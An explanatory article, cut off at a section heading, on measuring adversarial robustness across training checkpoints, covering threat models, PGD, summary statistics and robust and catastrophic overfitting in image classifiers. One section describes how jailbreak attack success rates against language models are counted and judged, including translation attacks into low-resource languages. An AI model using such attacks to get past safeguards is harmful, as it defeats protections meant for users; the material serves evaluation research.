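# Measuring adversarial robustness across a training run: summary numbers and the late losses they hide

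## Checkpoints, attacks and summary numbers

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's resistance to inputs deliberately chosen to make it fail. Against an image classifier, the attacker alters pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model misclassifies the image. Against a language model, the attacker looks for wording that gets the model to help with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers usually report robustness as one number for one finished model. But robustness changes over the hours or months of training, and sometimes falls near the end.

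A training run changes a model's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, in small steps so that the model does better on a body of examples. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology reference from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates this training stage from the deployment stage, when the model makes predictions on new data. Attackers at the training stage corrupt the data or the weights, while those at the deployment stage can alter the inputs, which is called evasion. Measuring robustness over a training run mixes the two stages, because the researcher runs an evasion attack on models whose training hasn't finished.

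Checkpoints make this possible. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Engineers save them anyway, since a crash would otherwise destroy the work, and anyone who holds the file can load it and attack it like a finished model. Attacking a series of checkpoints from one run gives a series of robustness measurements, the robustness trajectory. (Some papers use "trajectory" for a different thing, the path of an attack's own search through altered versions of one input, as in Durgule's *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026).)

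### What the attacker may do

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which specifies what attackers may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines the threat model by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

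In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a classifier $C$ assigns a label to an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the altered input $x^{adv}$ gets any wrong label, $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if $x^{adv}$ gets one particular wrong label $y^*$, so that $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$. Targeted attacks are harder, so the same model looks more robust against them.

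An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should still work when its design is public. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse doesn't hold.

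For images, the attacker may usually replace $x$ with any $x'$ within a set distance, $\mathcal{D}(x,x') \leq \epsilon$. With the popular $\ell_\infty$ distance, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The attacker's resources matter too, especially for language models, where no such simple distance exists. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) includes computational effort in the attacker's description, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) divides resources into query, computation and time budgets.

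All of this has to stay fixed from one checkpoint to the next. Durgule trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, against attacks with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Under attack at that limit, the network classified 72.98% of the test pictures correctly. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the same weights classified only 8.35% correctly. If someone measured an early checkpoint at the smaller limit and a late one at the larger, the curve would show a collapse that training did not cause. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results from different papers are routinely incomparable because their assumptions differ, but within a single run the researcher controls those assumptions.

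### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within the threat model. For a classifier $f$, $N$ test inputs and the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the ideal quantity is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon\big].$$

Robustness is hard to measure because a system must withstand every permitted change to an input. Random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. Checking every permitted change is usually infeasible too, so researchers search for a damaging change to each input and count the inputs for which they find none.

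The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, describe the usual version. It begins with a random permitted change $\delta$, works out in which direction each pixel should move to increase the model's error $\ell$, takes a step of size $\alpha$ that way, and cuts back anything that has gone over the limit:

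$$\delta \leftarrow \max\big(\min\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f(x+\delta),y),\ \epsilon\big),\ -\epsilon\big).$$

Durgule repeated this for 20 steps from each of three random starting points and kept the worst outcome for each picture, so a picture counted as robust only if none of the three searches made the model misclassify it.

A search can miss a damaging change that exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate of the true value, and the size of the overestimate can vary between checkpoints. Carlini and colleagues warn of gradient masking, where a model's gradients stop giving the search useful directions although just as many damaging inputs exist as before. If that happens midway through a run, measured robust accuracy rises even though the model is no more robust. Stronger attacks reduce this risk but require more computation at every checkpoint.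 A workable compromise, used in *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023), is to run ten-step PGD for the curve over the epochs and AutoAttack, a stronger bundle of several attacks, on only the best and last checkpoints.

### Attack success rate

Studies of language models more often report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts or target behaviours on which the attack succeeds within its budget. One minus the ASR is on the same scale as robust accuracy, with higher values meaning more robust. Studies differ in what they count when they calculate the ASR.

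Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, count attempts. For a behaviour $y$, an attack $g$ produces $N$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the model $f$ writes a reply of up to $T$ tokens (word fragments) to each, and a classifier $c$ returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if not:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i),y).$$

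*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the other common form, which counts goals. Each goal is a harmful request that gets up to $K$ replies, and it counts as a success if any of them passes. If each reply passes independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ replies passes is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.01$, the same model and attack give a success rate of 1% with one reply and about 60% with 90.

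The two forms can also move differently as a model changes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled replies from Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings of the randomness in word choice. As temperature, the main randomness setting, increased, the single-try success rate stayed near 0.2 until the highest temperatures, while the rate for at least one success in 49 tries climbed steadily. More randomness had created small chances of success on requests that previously had almost none. The same can happen between checkpoints. Suppose one checkpoint complies every time with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the rest, and a later one complies a fifth of the time with all 100. Single-try ASR is 20% for both, so its trajectory would be flat, but with 50 tries per request ASR is 20% for the first and practically 100% for the second.

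ASR also depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The attacks succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only checked that stock refusal phrases were absent, but in 2.7% when a language model graded the replies for specific, convincing content. Many of the apparent successes with Vicuna, one of the models, were translations of the request back into English. Mazeika and colleagues found that under simple text-matching judges, ASR could also shift by up to 30% depending on the number of tokens generated, and they fixed that number at 512.

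A fixed judge doesn't fully solve this. Let $\alpha$ be the true success probability, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that for single tries the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems both have $\alpha = 0.5$ and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured value is 0.60 for one and 0.46 for the other because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them. The example compares separate systems, but the formula also applies to two checkpoints of one system if training has changed the style of the replies between them, so it is worth reading the replies before calling a late change of several points a loss.

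### Seven ways to summarise a run

The trajectory is $R(t_1), R(t_2), \dots, R(t_n)$, where $t_i$ is the time of the $i$-th checkpoint, measured in steps, epochs or hours. A run with 200 checkpoints gives 200 values, so a paper that compares twenty training methods can't print them all. Papers usually summarize the values in the following ways.

- The final value is robustness at the last checkpoint, $F = R(t_n)$.
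- The best value is the highest measured anywhere, $B = \max_i R(t_i)$.
- The trajectory mean is the plain average, $\bar R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(t_i)$.
- The time-weighted mean is the area under the trajectory divided by the length of training between the first and last checkpoints. With straight lines between neighbouring checkpoints, $\bar R_{\text{time}} = \frac{1}{t_n-t_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(t_{i+1}-t_i)\,\frac{R(t_i)+R(t_{i+1})}{2}$.
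- The minimum after warm-up leaves out the first $w$ checkpoints, when the model has hardly learned anything, and takes the lowest value after that, $M = \min_{i>w} R(t_i)$.
- The best-minus-final gap is $G = B - F$.
- The maximum drawdown is the largest fall from an earlier high. The drawdown at checkpoint $i$ is $D(t_i) = \max_{j\leq i} R(t_j) - R(t_i)$, and the maximum drawdown is $D^* = \max_i D(t_i)$.

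Authors vary the definitions of these summary numbers. Rice and colleagues, who named robust overfitting, report the lowest robust error at any point in training as "best", but their "final" is an average over the last five epochs, which makes it less noisy. They also report the difference between the two. The time-weighted mean is useful because people rarely save checkpoints at even intervals. If an engineer saves ten checkpoints in the first hour and one in each of the next ten hours, the plain mean gives half its weight to the first hour.

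Drawdown comes from finance, where it describes how far an investment account has dropped below its earlier peak. *On Control of Drawdown* (2026) divides the drop by the peak to get a percentage and mentions the undivided version as an alternative. For robustness the undivided version is easier to read, because a point of robust accuracy is one test input in a hundred whatever the starting level. A fall from 80 to 60 and a fall from 40 to 20 are both 20 points, although the first is a quarter of the peak and the second is half. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, brought drawdown to training curves, in order to catch losses that build up from many small drops. (They write it with the sign reversed, and average the worst drawdowns instead of taking the largest.)

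At the last checkpoint, the highest value so far is the best value of the whole run, so the drawdown there equals the gap $G$. The maximum drawdown $D^*$ therefore can't be smaller than $G$. The two can differ when a model recovers. For example, a run with values 50, 20 and 50 has a gap of 0 and a maximum drawdown of 30.

Chan and colleagues caution that their drawdown measure should be compared only between runs evaluated at the same frequency. For the maximum drawdown, $D^*$, the reason is that extra checkpoints can raise the figure but can't lower it. $D^*$ is the largest fall between any checkpoint and a later one, and each extra checkpoint adds pairs to compare without removing any.

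### Two invented runs

The following numbers are invented. Two runs each have ten evenly spaced checkpoints, and the entries are robust accuracy in per cent.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 30 | 40 | 45 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Run B | 45 | 52 | 55 | 56 | 56 | 55 | 50 | 40 | 32 | 22 |

Run A gains robustness slowly and levels off, while Run B gains it quickly, peaks at the fourth and fifth checkpoints, and then loses more than half of it. The following summary numbers use the first three checkpoints as warm-up.

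| Summary | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Final value | 50 | 22 |
| Best value | 50 | 56 |
| Trajectory mean | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| Time-weighted mean | 47.0 | 47.7 |
| Minimum after warm-up | 48 | 22 |
| Best-minus-final gap | 0 | 34 |
| Maximum drawdown | 0 | 34 |

The two means match to the decimal because B's early lead exactly offsets its late deficit. B is ahead by a total of 56 points over the first six checkpoints, level with A at the seventh, and behind by a total of 56 over the last three. The time-weighted mean puts B slightly ahead. With straight lines between checkpoints, the first and last measurements get half the weight of the others because each borders only one interval. A is at its worst at the first checkpoint and B at the last. B's low point is further below the middle of its run than A's is, so B gains more from the reduced weight. B also has the higher best value.

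### How little a late fall can move the mean

The tie is contrived, but the weakness behind it is general. Take a run of $n$ checkpoints and compare it with an imaginary twin, $R'(t_i)$, in which the late fall never happened. Suppose the fall affects only the last fraction $f$ of the measurements, so $fn$ of them, and costs at most $d$ points at each. Everywhere else the runs agree. Then

$$\bar R' - \bar R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R'(t_i)-R(t_i)\big) \leq \frac{1}{n}\cdot fn\cdot d = fd.$$

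A fall of 30 points over the last tenth of the measurements lowers the mean by at most 3 points. This limit is the same for ten evenly spaced checkpoints as for a thousand, because the number of checkpoints, $n$, cancels.

A gradual decline lowers the mean by much less than the bound. If run B had stayed at 56 from the fifth checkpoint on, its mean would have been 54.4, so the decline lowered the mean by 8.1 points, while the bound with $f = 0.5$ and $d = 34$ is 17. A last-minute fall can have an even smaller effect on the time-weighted mean. With ten evenly spaced checkpoints, the last one has a weight of one eighteenth, so a 30-point drop there alone lowers the mean by about 1.7 points.

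Mean robustness over the run is a reasonable summary if people use the model throughout training, as with a system that keeps learning from live data, because it is close to what those users experienced. But someone who releases the last checkpoint gets $R(t_n)$, and for that person the mean can rank training methods in the wrong order. A gain of only $fd/(1-f)$ over the rest of the run offsets a loss of $d$ over the last fraction $f$, so 3.3 points is enough to offset a 30-point loss over the last tenth. A change to the training method that raises robustness by 4 points for nine tenths of the run and then lowers it by 30 would therefore raise the mean.

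## Adversarial training of image classifiers: the best checkpoint and the last

Run B was invented, but image classifiers often follow a milder version of its curve when researchers train them to resist attack. The standard way to do that is adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures that an attack has just altered to fool it. Written as a formula, training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

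$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\leq\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a training picture, $y_i$ its correct label and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the permitted change that does most damage to each picture. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, which is to choose weights that keep the loss low even on those worst cases.

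Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with the same PGD search that serves to measure robustness. One training step goes like this:

1. Draw a small batch of training pictures (128 of them in the CIFAR-10 runs of Rice and colleagues).
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each picture, usually for ten steps.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.
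4. Throw the altered pictures away and draw the next batch.

The altered pictures have to be generated again for each update because each one exploits the model's current weights. An attack with ten steps needs ten gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

### A peak just after the learning rate drops

In their main experiment, Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Training ran for 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

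Training looked normal until the first cut in the learning rate. Robust accuracy on the test pictures then jumped to 56.8%, its highest value in the run, and declined to 48.6% by the end. The same pattern appeared on SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes) and ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection). It appeared with both the $\ell_\infty$ limit and an $\ell_2$ limit, which caps the straight-line distance between the original and the altered picture. The paper reports error rates, which the following table converts to accuracies in per cent. The last column gives the change in clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test pictures, from the best checkpoint to the last.

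| Dataset and limit | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ | 61.0 | 54.4 | 6.6 | +0.2 |
| SVHN, $\ell_2$ | 74.8 | 73.6 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 56.8 | 48.6 | 8.2 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 71.6 | 68.9 | 2.7 | +0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 28.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | +1.4 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ | 43.2 | 37.5 | 5.7 | −2.4 |
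| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 37.3 | 14.5 | 22.8 | −13.5 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 37.0 | 5.2 | 31.8 | −23.1 |

For the ImageNet rows, Rice and colleagues took released models and trained them further. The $\ell_\infty$ model's robustness started at 33.6%, reached 37.3% at one checkpoint and then deteriorated. It varied widely from epoch to epoch, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points over the last five, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, though it is much larger than 8.9 points.

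Robustness peaked right after a cut in the learning rate, so the schedule seemed a likely cause of the later decline. Rice and colleagues replaced the sudden cut with several gradual ones. The curves became smoother, but robustness still declined after its peak, and the peaks were lower. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, the decline began before any cut, which suggests that a low learning rate matters more than the timing of the cut. Wider networks were generally more robust at both their best and last checkpoints, but the gap between the two remained.

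A cyclic schedule, in which the learning rate rises and then falls to zero, came closest to avoiding the decline. In a 50-epoch run with a single-step attack that takes less compute, the last checkpoint was about as robust as the best one from a 200-epoch run. But this required the right number of epochs, because too few left the network undertrained and too many brought the decline back.

### Training robustness and clean accuracy

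Someone who watched only the training data would not notice any of this. After the peak, the loss on attacked training pictures keeps falling while the loss on attacked test pictures rises, and this is why Rice and colleagues called the effect robust overfitting. The network can fit the attacked training set almost completely. In Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, networks trained without the usual safeguards against overfitting reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on it. (Catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in training on single-step attacks, is a separate problem, and a stronger attack on the training pictures does expose it.)

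Clean accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing a robust checkpoint, because in five of the eight rows it rose slightly while robustness fell. On CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, the last checkpoint was 0.5 points more accurate than the most robust one on unaltered images, but 8.2 points less accurate on attacked images.

The trajectory mean would also have understated the loss. The decline lasted at most the second half of the run and never went much more than 8.2 points below the peak, so by the bound $fd$ it lowered the mean by at most about 4 points compared with a run that stayed at its peak.

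### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping an earlier checkpoint. It turned out to explain much of the progress that researchers had credited to new training methods. TRADES, then one of the leading methods, minimizes the loss on the clean image plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and altered images. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%, well above what people expected of plain adversarial training. But its public code stopped training after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES for a full schedule, it lost about six points and finished at 49.4%. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best checkpoint and tested with the same network design and 20-step attack, reached 57.7%.

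They then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a smaller network, whose robust accuracy peaked at 53.3% without them. Two of these penalise large weights. Cutout blanks out part of each picture, and mixup blends pairs of pictures and their labels. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 47.0% with the better weight penalty, 50.9% with mixup and 51.2% with cutout. Early stopping gave 53.1%.

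The peaks help to explain why early stopping did so well. With cutout, mixup and one of the weight penalties, the best checkpoint reached between 53.3% and 53.7%, about the same as without them. These remedies could therefore only reduce the loss of robustness after the peak, which a run that stops at the peak avoids anyway. Turning them up further didn't help, because the network then fitted the training data too poorly to become robust.

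One remedy, adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier, did better, raising the best robust accuracy to 59.8%. But robustness fluctuated so much late in that run that the final average was only 52.9%. Rice and colleagues attribute most of that gap to the fluctuations rather than to overfitting, so a large difference between the best and final values isn't always a sign of decline.

If the test set is used to pick the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy, it no longer represents data that nobody has used to make decisions. The best value is also biased upward, since some measurements are high by luck. Rice and colleagues instead set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them at each epoch, and kept the checkpoint that did best on them. That checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test set, 0.2 points below the 53.3% they would have got by choosing on the test set. The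 held-out images have to be attacked, because choosing on clean images would often lead to a later checkpoint.

### Two numbers per method

After 2020, many papers on adversarial training began reporting each method's robustness at both the best and last checkpoints. Dong and colleagues use separate columns for the best value, the final value and the difference. *MEAT* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) puts the last value in brackets after the best. The following figures from *MEAT* are for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, and the gaps are calculated from them by subtraction.

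| Method | Best | Last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.93 | 44.42 | 4.51 |
| TRADES | 55.48 | 53.19 | 2.29 |
| MART | 56.24 | 51.78 | 4.46 |
| AWP | 58.18 | 56.55 | 1.63 |
| Plain, with weight averaging | 57.78 | 54.93 | 2.85 |
| SEAT | 59.25 | 51.95 | 7.30 |
| MEAT | 60.08 | 58.89 | 1.19 |

How methods rank can depend on whether they are compared at the best checkpoint or the last. MART, which gives extra weight to images the network gets wrong, beats TRADES by 0.76 points at the best checkpoint but loses to it by 1.41 at the last. SEAT ranks second of the seven methods at the best checkpoint and fifth at the last. The best-checkpoint results matter most to someone who plans to use early stopping, and the last-checkpoint results to someone who will train to the end.

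The size of the gap also depends on the attack. Under the stronger AutoAttack, MART falls from 53.02% to 45.74%, a loss of 7.3 points instead of 4.5. Dong and colleagues choose the best checkpoint by ten-step PGD on the test set and then report several other attacks on that checkpoint, so their "best" AutoAttack figure may not be the highest of the run. Reporting only the best and last checkpoints also leaves out when the peak came and what happened between them.

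### Averaging weights is not averaging measurements

Three of the methods in the table combine the weights from many moments of training into one network. In the simplest version, the trainer keeps a second set of weights $\bar\theta$ next to the ones in training and updates it at each step by

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta,$$

with $\tau$ slightly below 1. The weights in training jitter from step to step, and much of the jitter cancels in the average.

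Weight averaging is different from the trajectory mean, although both average over a run. The trajectory mean combines measurements of existing networks, so it can never exceed the best of them. Weight averaging makes a new network, which has to be attacked to measure its robustness. Suppose a network had a single weight and its loss were $\theta^2$. Checkpoints at $\theta=-1$ and $\theta=1$ would each have a loss of 1, so the mean of the two measurements would also be 1, but the averaged network, at $\theta=0$, would have a loss of 0. Averaging can also do harm. If the loss were $(\theta^2-1)^2$, both checkpoints would have a loss of 0 and the averaged network would have a loss of 1. Weight averaging works when the checkpoints lie around the same low region of the loss, which is more likely for neighbouring checkpoints of one run than for unrelated networks.

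Weight averaging only partly flattens the late decline, cutting the gap in the table from 4.51 to 2.85 points. In Hu and colleagues' curves for a smaller network, the averaged version peaked higher but then lost robustness about as fast as the plain one. They attribute this to the growing share of overfitted weights in the average late in training. Some of these weights have abnormally large or small values, which averaging dilutes but does not remove. MEAT instead takes the median of each weight over the saved checkpoints, which ignores extremes, and its gap is 1.19 points.

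They attribute SEAT's much larger gap to its favouring recent checkpoints, and say that ordinary weight averaging counts all checkpoints equally. That explanation may be right, but the update rule above, which they give for ordinary averaging, also favours recent checkpoints, so the contrast is less clear than they suggest.

The table also suggests that weight averaging raises the best value by almost nine points. This is probably a large overestimate, because the table's figure for plain adversarial training is low. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* reports 55.06% for plain training with early stopping and 55.34% with weight averaging, using the same type of network, the same dataset and 20-step PGD. Under AutoAttack and with a smaller network, the same paper finds that averaging is better than early stopping by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.6 on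 Tiny-ImageNet, a cut-down ImageNet, but worse by 5.5 points on SVHN.

The paper's own method decides from held-out data how much of each stretch of training to keep. It records how the weights changed over several successive stretches, $\Delta w^1,\dots,\Delta w^k$, and builds the network

$$w+\alpha^1\Delta w^1+\dots+\alpha^k\Delta w^k,$$

with each $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and chosen to lower the loss on attacked pictures that the network hasn't trained on. A stretch that only helped on the training set can get an $\alpha$ near zero. In a sense this is early stopping made gradual, since ordinary early stopping amounts to setting every $\alpha$ to 1 up to some point and to 0 after it. A version with separate coefficients for different blocks of the network reached 51.83% on SVHN, where early stopping had given 45.72% and plain averaging 40.24%.

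### Why does it happen?

Researchers don't agree on a single cause. Dong and colleagues blame memorised labels. The usual training label is "one-hot": it gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to all others. That is reasonable for a clear photograph of a ship, but less so for a picture close to the boundary between two classes, once an attacker has pushed it towards the wrong side. They argue that the network first learns the easy pictures and later memorises these hard ones, which makes it less robust on new pictures.

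They offer two pieces of evidence. When they trained with a small $\epsilon$, so that the attacker couldn't push pictures far, robust overfitting did not occur. And when they trained two networks from different random starts, the same pictures were hard for both. The rank correlation between the two networks' losses on the training pictures was 0.85, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the pictures and not in the accidents of one run. They also showed that such networks have plenty of room for memorising. With TRADES, a network reached almost 100% robust accuracy on training pictures whose labels were completely random. (Plain adversarial training failed to converge on random labels.)

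None of this proves that memorising the hard pictures causes the decline. A small $\epsilon$ makes the whole task easier, and pictures can be hard for every network without doing any harm. Dong and colleagues found more persuasive evidence by interfering with the memorising. They kept a running average of the network's past answers for each training picture and penalised the network for moving away from it, which discourages late jumps to full confidence. Under ten-step PGD, the gap between the best and final checkpoints shrank from 7.72 points to 0.96, and the best accuracy rose from 52.64% to 55.79%. Label smoothing, which replaces the one-hot label with a slightly less confident one, still left a gap of 4.80 points. If overconfident labels were the only cause, one might have expected it to do better, although it softens every label equally and not just the doubtful ones.

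Another explanation is that the final weights lie in a sharp minimum, where the loss rises steeply when the weights move a little, rather than a flat one, where it rises slowly. On this account, the loss on new pictures is a slightly shifted version of the loss on the training pictures, and a small shift raises the loss more in a sharp minimum than in a flat one. AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) therefore attacks the weights as well as the pictures during training, so that weights do well only if the loss is low all around them. Its gap in the table is 1.63 points, compared with 4.51 for plain training.

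Dong and colleagues compared flatness with three other measures of a network's complexity by checking which tracked the gap between training and test robustness. Two of these three were based on the size of the weights and one on how sharply the loss curves as the input changes. All three could be lower for networks trained on random labels than for networks trained on true ones, when they should be higher. Flatness in the weights tracked the gap more reliably, but this is still a correlation. AWP could help for reasons other than flatness, since disturbing the weights makes any close fit harder. The two explanations may also describe the same process, if memorising awkward pictures moves the weights into a sharp region, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

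A more recent suggestion is forgetting. The attack always targets the current weights, so the altered pictures change throughout training. Wang and Ding (2025), in *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, compare this to learning a series of tasks, where networks are known to get worse at earlier tasks as they learn new ones. They divided training into five stages, saved altered pictures that the network classified correctly in each stage, and tested the finished network on all of them. It misclassified about 10% on CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit and about 24% on Tiny-ImageNet. They then added a penalty that keeps the network's outputs close to those of its earlier checkpoints, with more weight on the checkpoints that classified correctly. The best-to-final gap fell to around 0.5 points, compared with 3.28 for TRADES on CIFAR-10.

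Wang and Ding's remedy is more convincing than their diagnosis, and they only conjecture that forgetting is part of the cause. On CIFAR-10, the finished network misclassified 9.8% of the saved pictures from the last stage and 11.6% of those from the first. If it were forgetting what it had learned earlier, its error rate should have been much higher on the early pictures. The small difference looks more like constant turnover, with the network learning to classify some pictures correctly while starting to get others wrong.

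### Fitting noise: a result from January 2026

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, come at the problem from statistics. They study models that predict a number instead of a class, and ask what happens when such a model interpolates, which means that it passes through every training value, or within some distance $\delta$ of it, noise included. The squared error under attack that the best possible model of this kind can guarantee is, up to constant factors,

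$$r^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}}+\int \mathbb{E}\max_{i\in S(x,r)}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2\,dx.$$

Here $r$ is how far the attacker can move the input, $n$ the number of training points, $d$ the number of input features and $\beta$ the smoothness of the true relationship. The first two terms apply to every method, and the integral is the extra error from interpolating. $S(x,r)$ is the set of training points within the attacker's reach from $x$, $\xi_i$ is the noise in the $i$-th training value, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The attacker moves the input to the training point in reach with the most noise, where the model reproduces that noise. This hardly matters on ordinary inputs, because a new input almost never lands exactly on a training point, and a model can interpolate and still have the best possible rate of ordinary error.

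More data can increase an interpolating method's error under attack, because it puts more noisy points within the attacker's reach. In one simulation, going from 80 to 300 training points raised this error from 1.23 to 2.25, while the error of a method that smooths over the noise fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

They also trained a neural network to predict the miles per gallon of cars from weight and horsepower, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, using a dataset of 392 cars. They trained it for 1,000 epochs on each of 100 random splits of the data and took the median errors. The error under attack reached its minimum at epoch 20 and the ordinary error at epoch 30. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the ordinary error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the error under an attack that could shift each input by 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The late rise was less pronounced when the network used all seven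 features as inputs.

This was ordinary training, not adversarial training, and a small regression network is very different from an image classifier. The theorem also relies on random noise in the training values, whereas the labels in CIFAR-10 are mostly correct. The result fits well with the memorisation account, in which the loss of robustness also comes from fitting individual training points too exactly, but it doesn't confirm that account. It does show that the late loss is not unique to adversarial training, since robustness peaked early and then declined in a model that was never trained against an attack.

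## Single-step adversarial training: a collapse the training attack does not show

PGD makes adversarial training slow, so researchers have long looked for a cheaper attack to train against. The cheapest common choice is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and takes one step:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x),y).$$

FGSM is a single PGD step that starts from the unaltered image and is long enough to move every pixel by the full $\epsilon$. If the loss were linear in the pixels, with gradient $g$, a change $\delta$ would raise it by $\sum_j \delta_j g_j$. Each term is largest at $\delta_j = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_j)$, so FGSM would find the worst permitted change exactly. Real losses are curved, and FGSM does worse the more they curve within the limit.

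Single-step adversarial training computes one gradient for the attack and one for the weights, so an epoch takes about as much compute as two ordinary epochs, compared with eleven for ten-step PGD. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in about 12 minutes with FGSM and in 69 minutes with seven-step PGD, using the same shortcuts for both.

### From robust to zero

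Wong and colleagues tested several versions of FGSM training at $\epsilon = 8/255$. Some started the attack from the unaltered picture and others from a random permitted change to it. They tested the trained models with a much stronger attack than FGSM, using 50 steps of PGD from each of ten random starts. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
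| FGSM, no random start | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93 | 40.38 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 |

The early-stopped rows show that the two runs ending at zero had been fairly robust earlier. They then lost all their robustness within a couple of epochs, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. In robust overfitting, by contrast, robustness on the training images keeps rising.

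The collapse also appears on the training data, so a very small test on training images can catch it. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD from one random start on a single batch of 128 training images, and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. At a true accuracy of 45%, the standard error for a batch this size is about 4.4 points, which is small enough to detect a fall to zero. The check would miss the gradual decline of robust overfitting, because it is too noisy and because it uses training images.

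### Why the FGSM curve goes up

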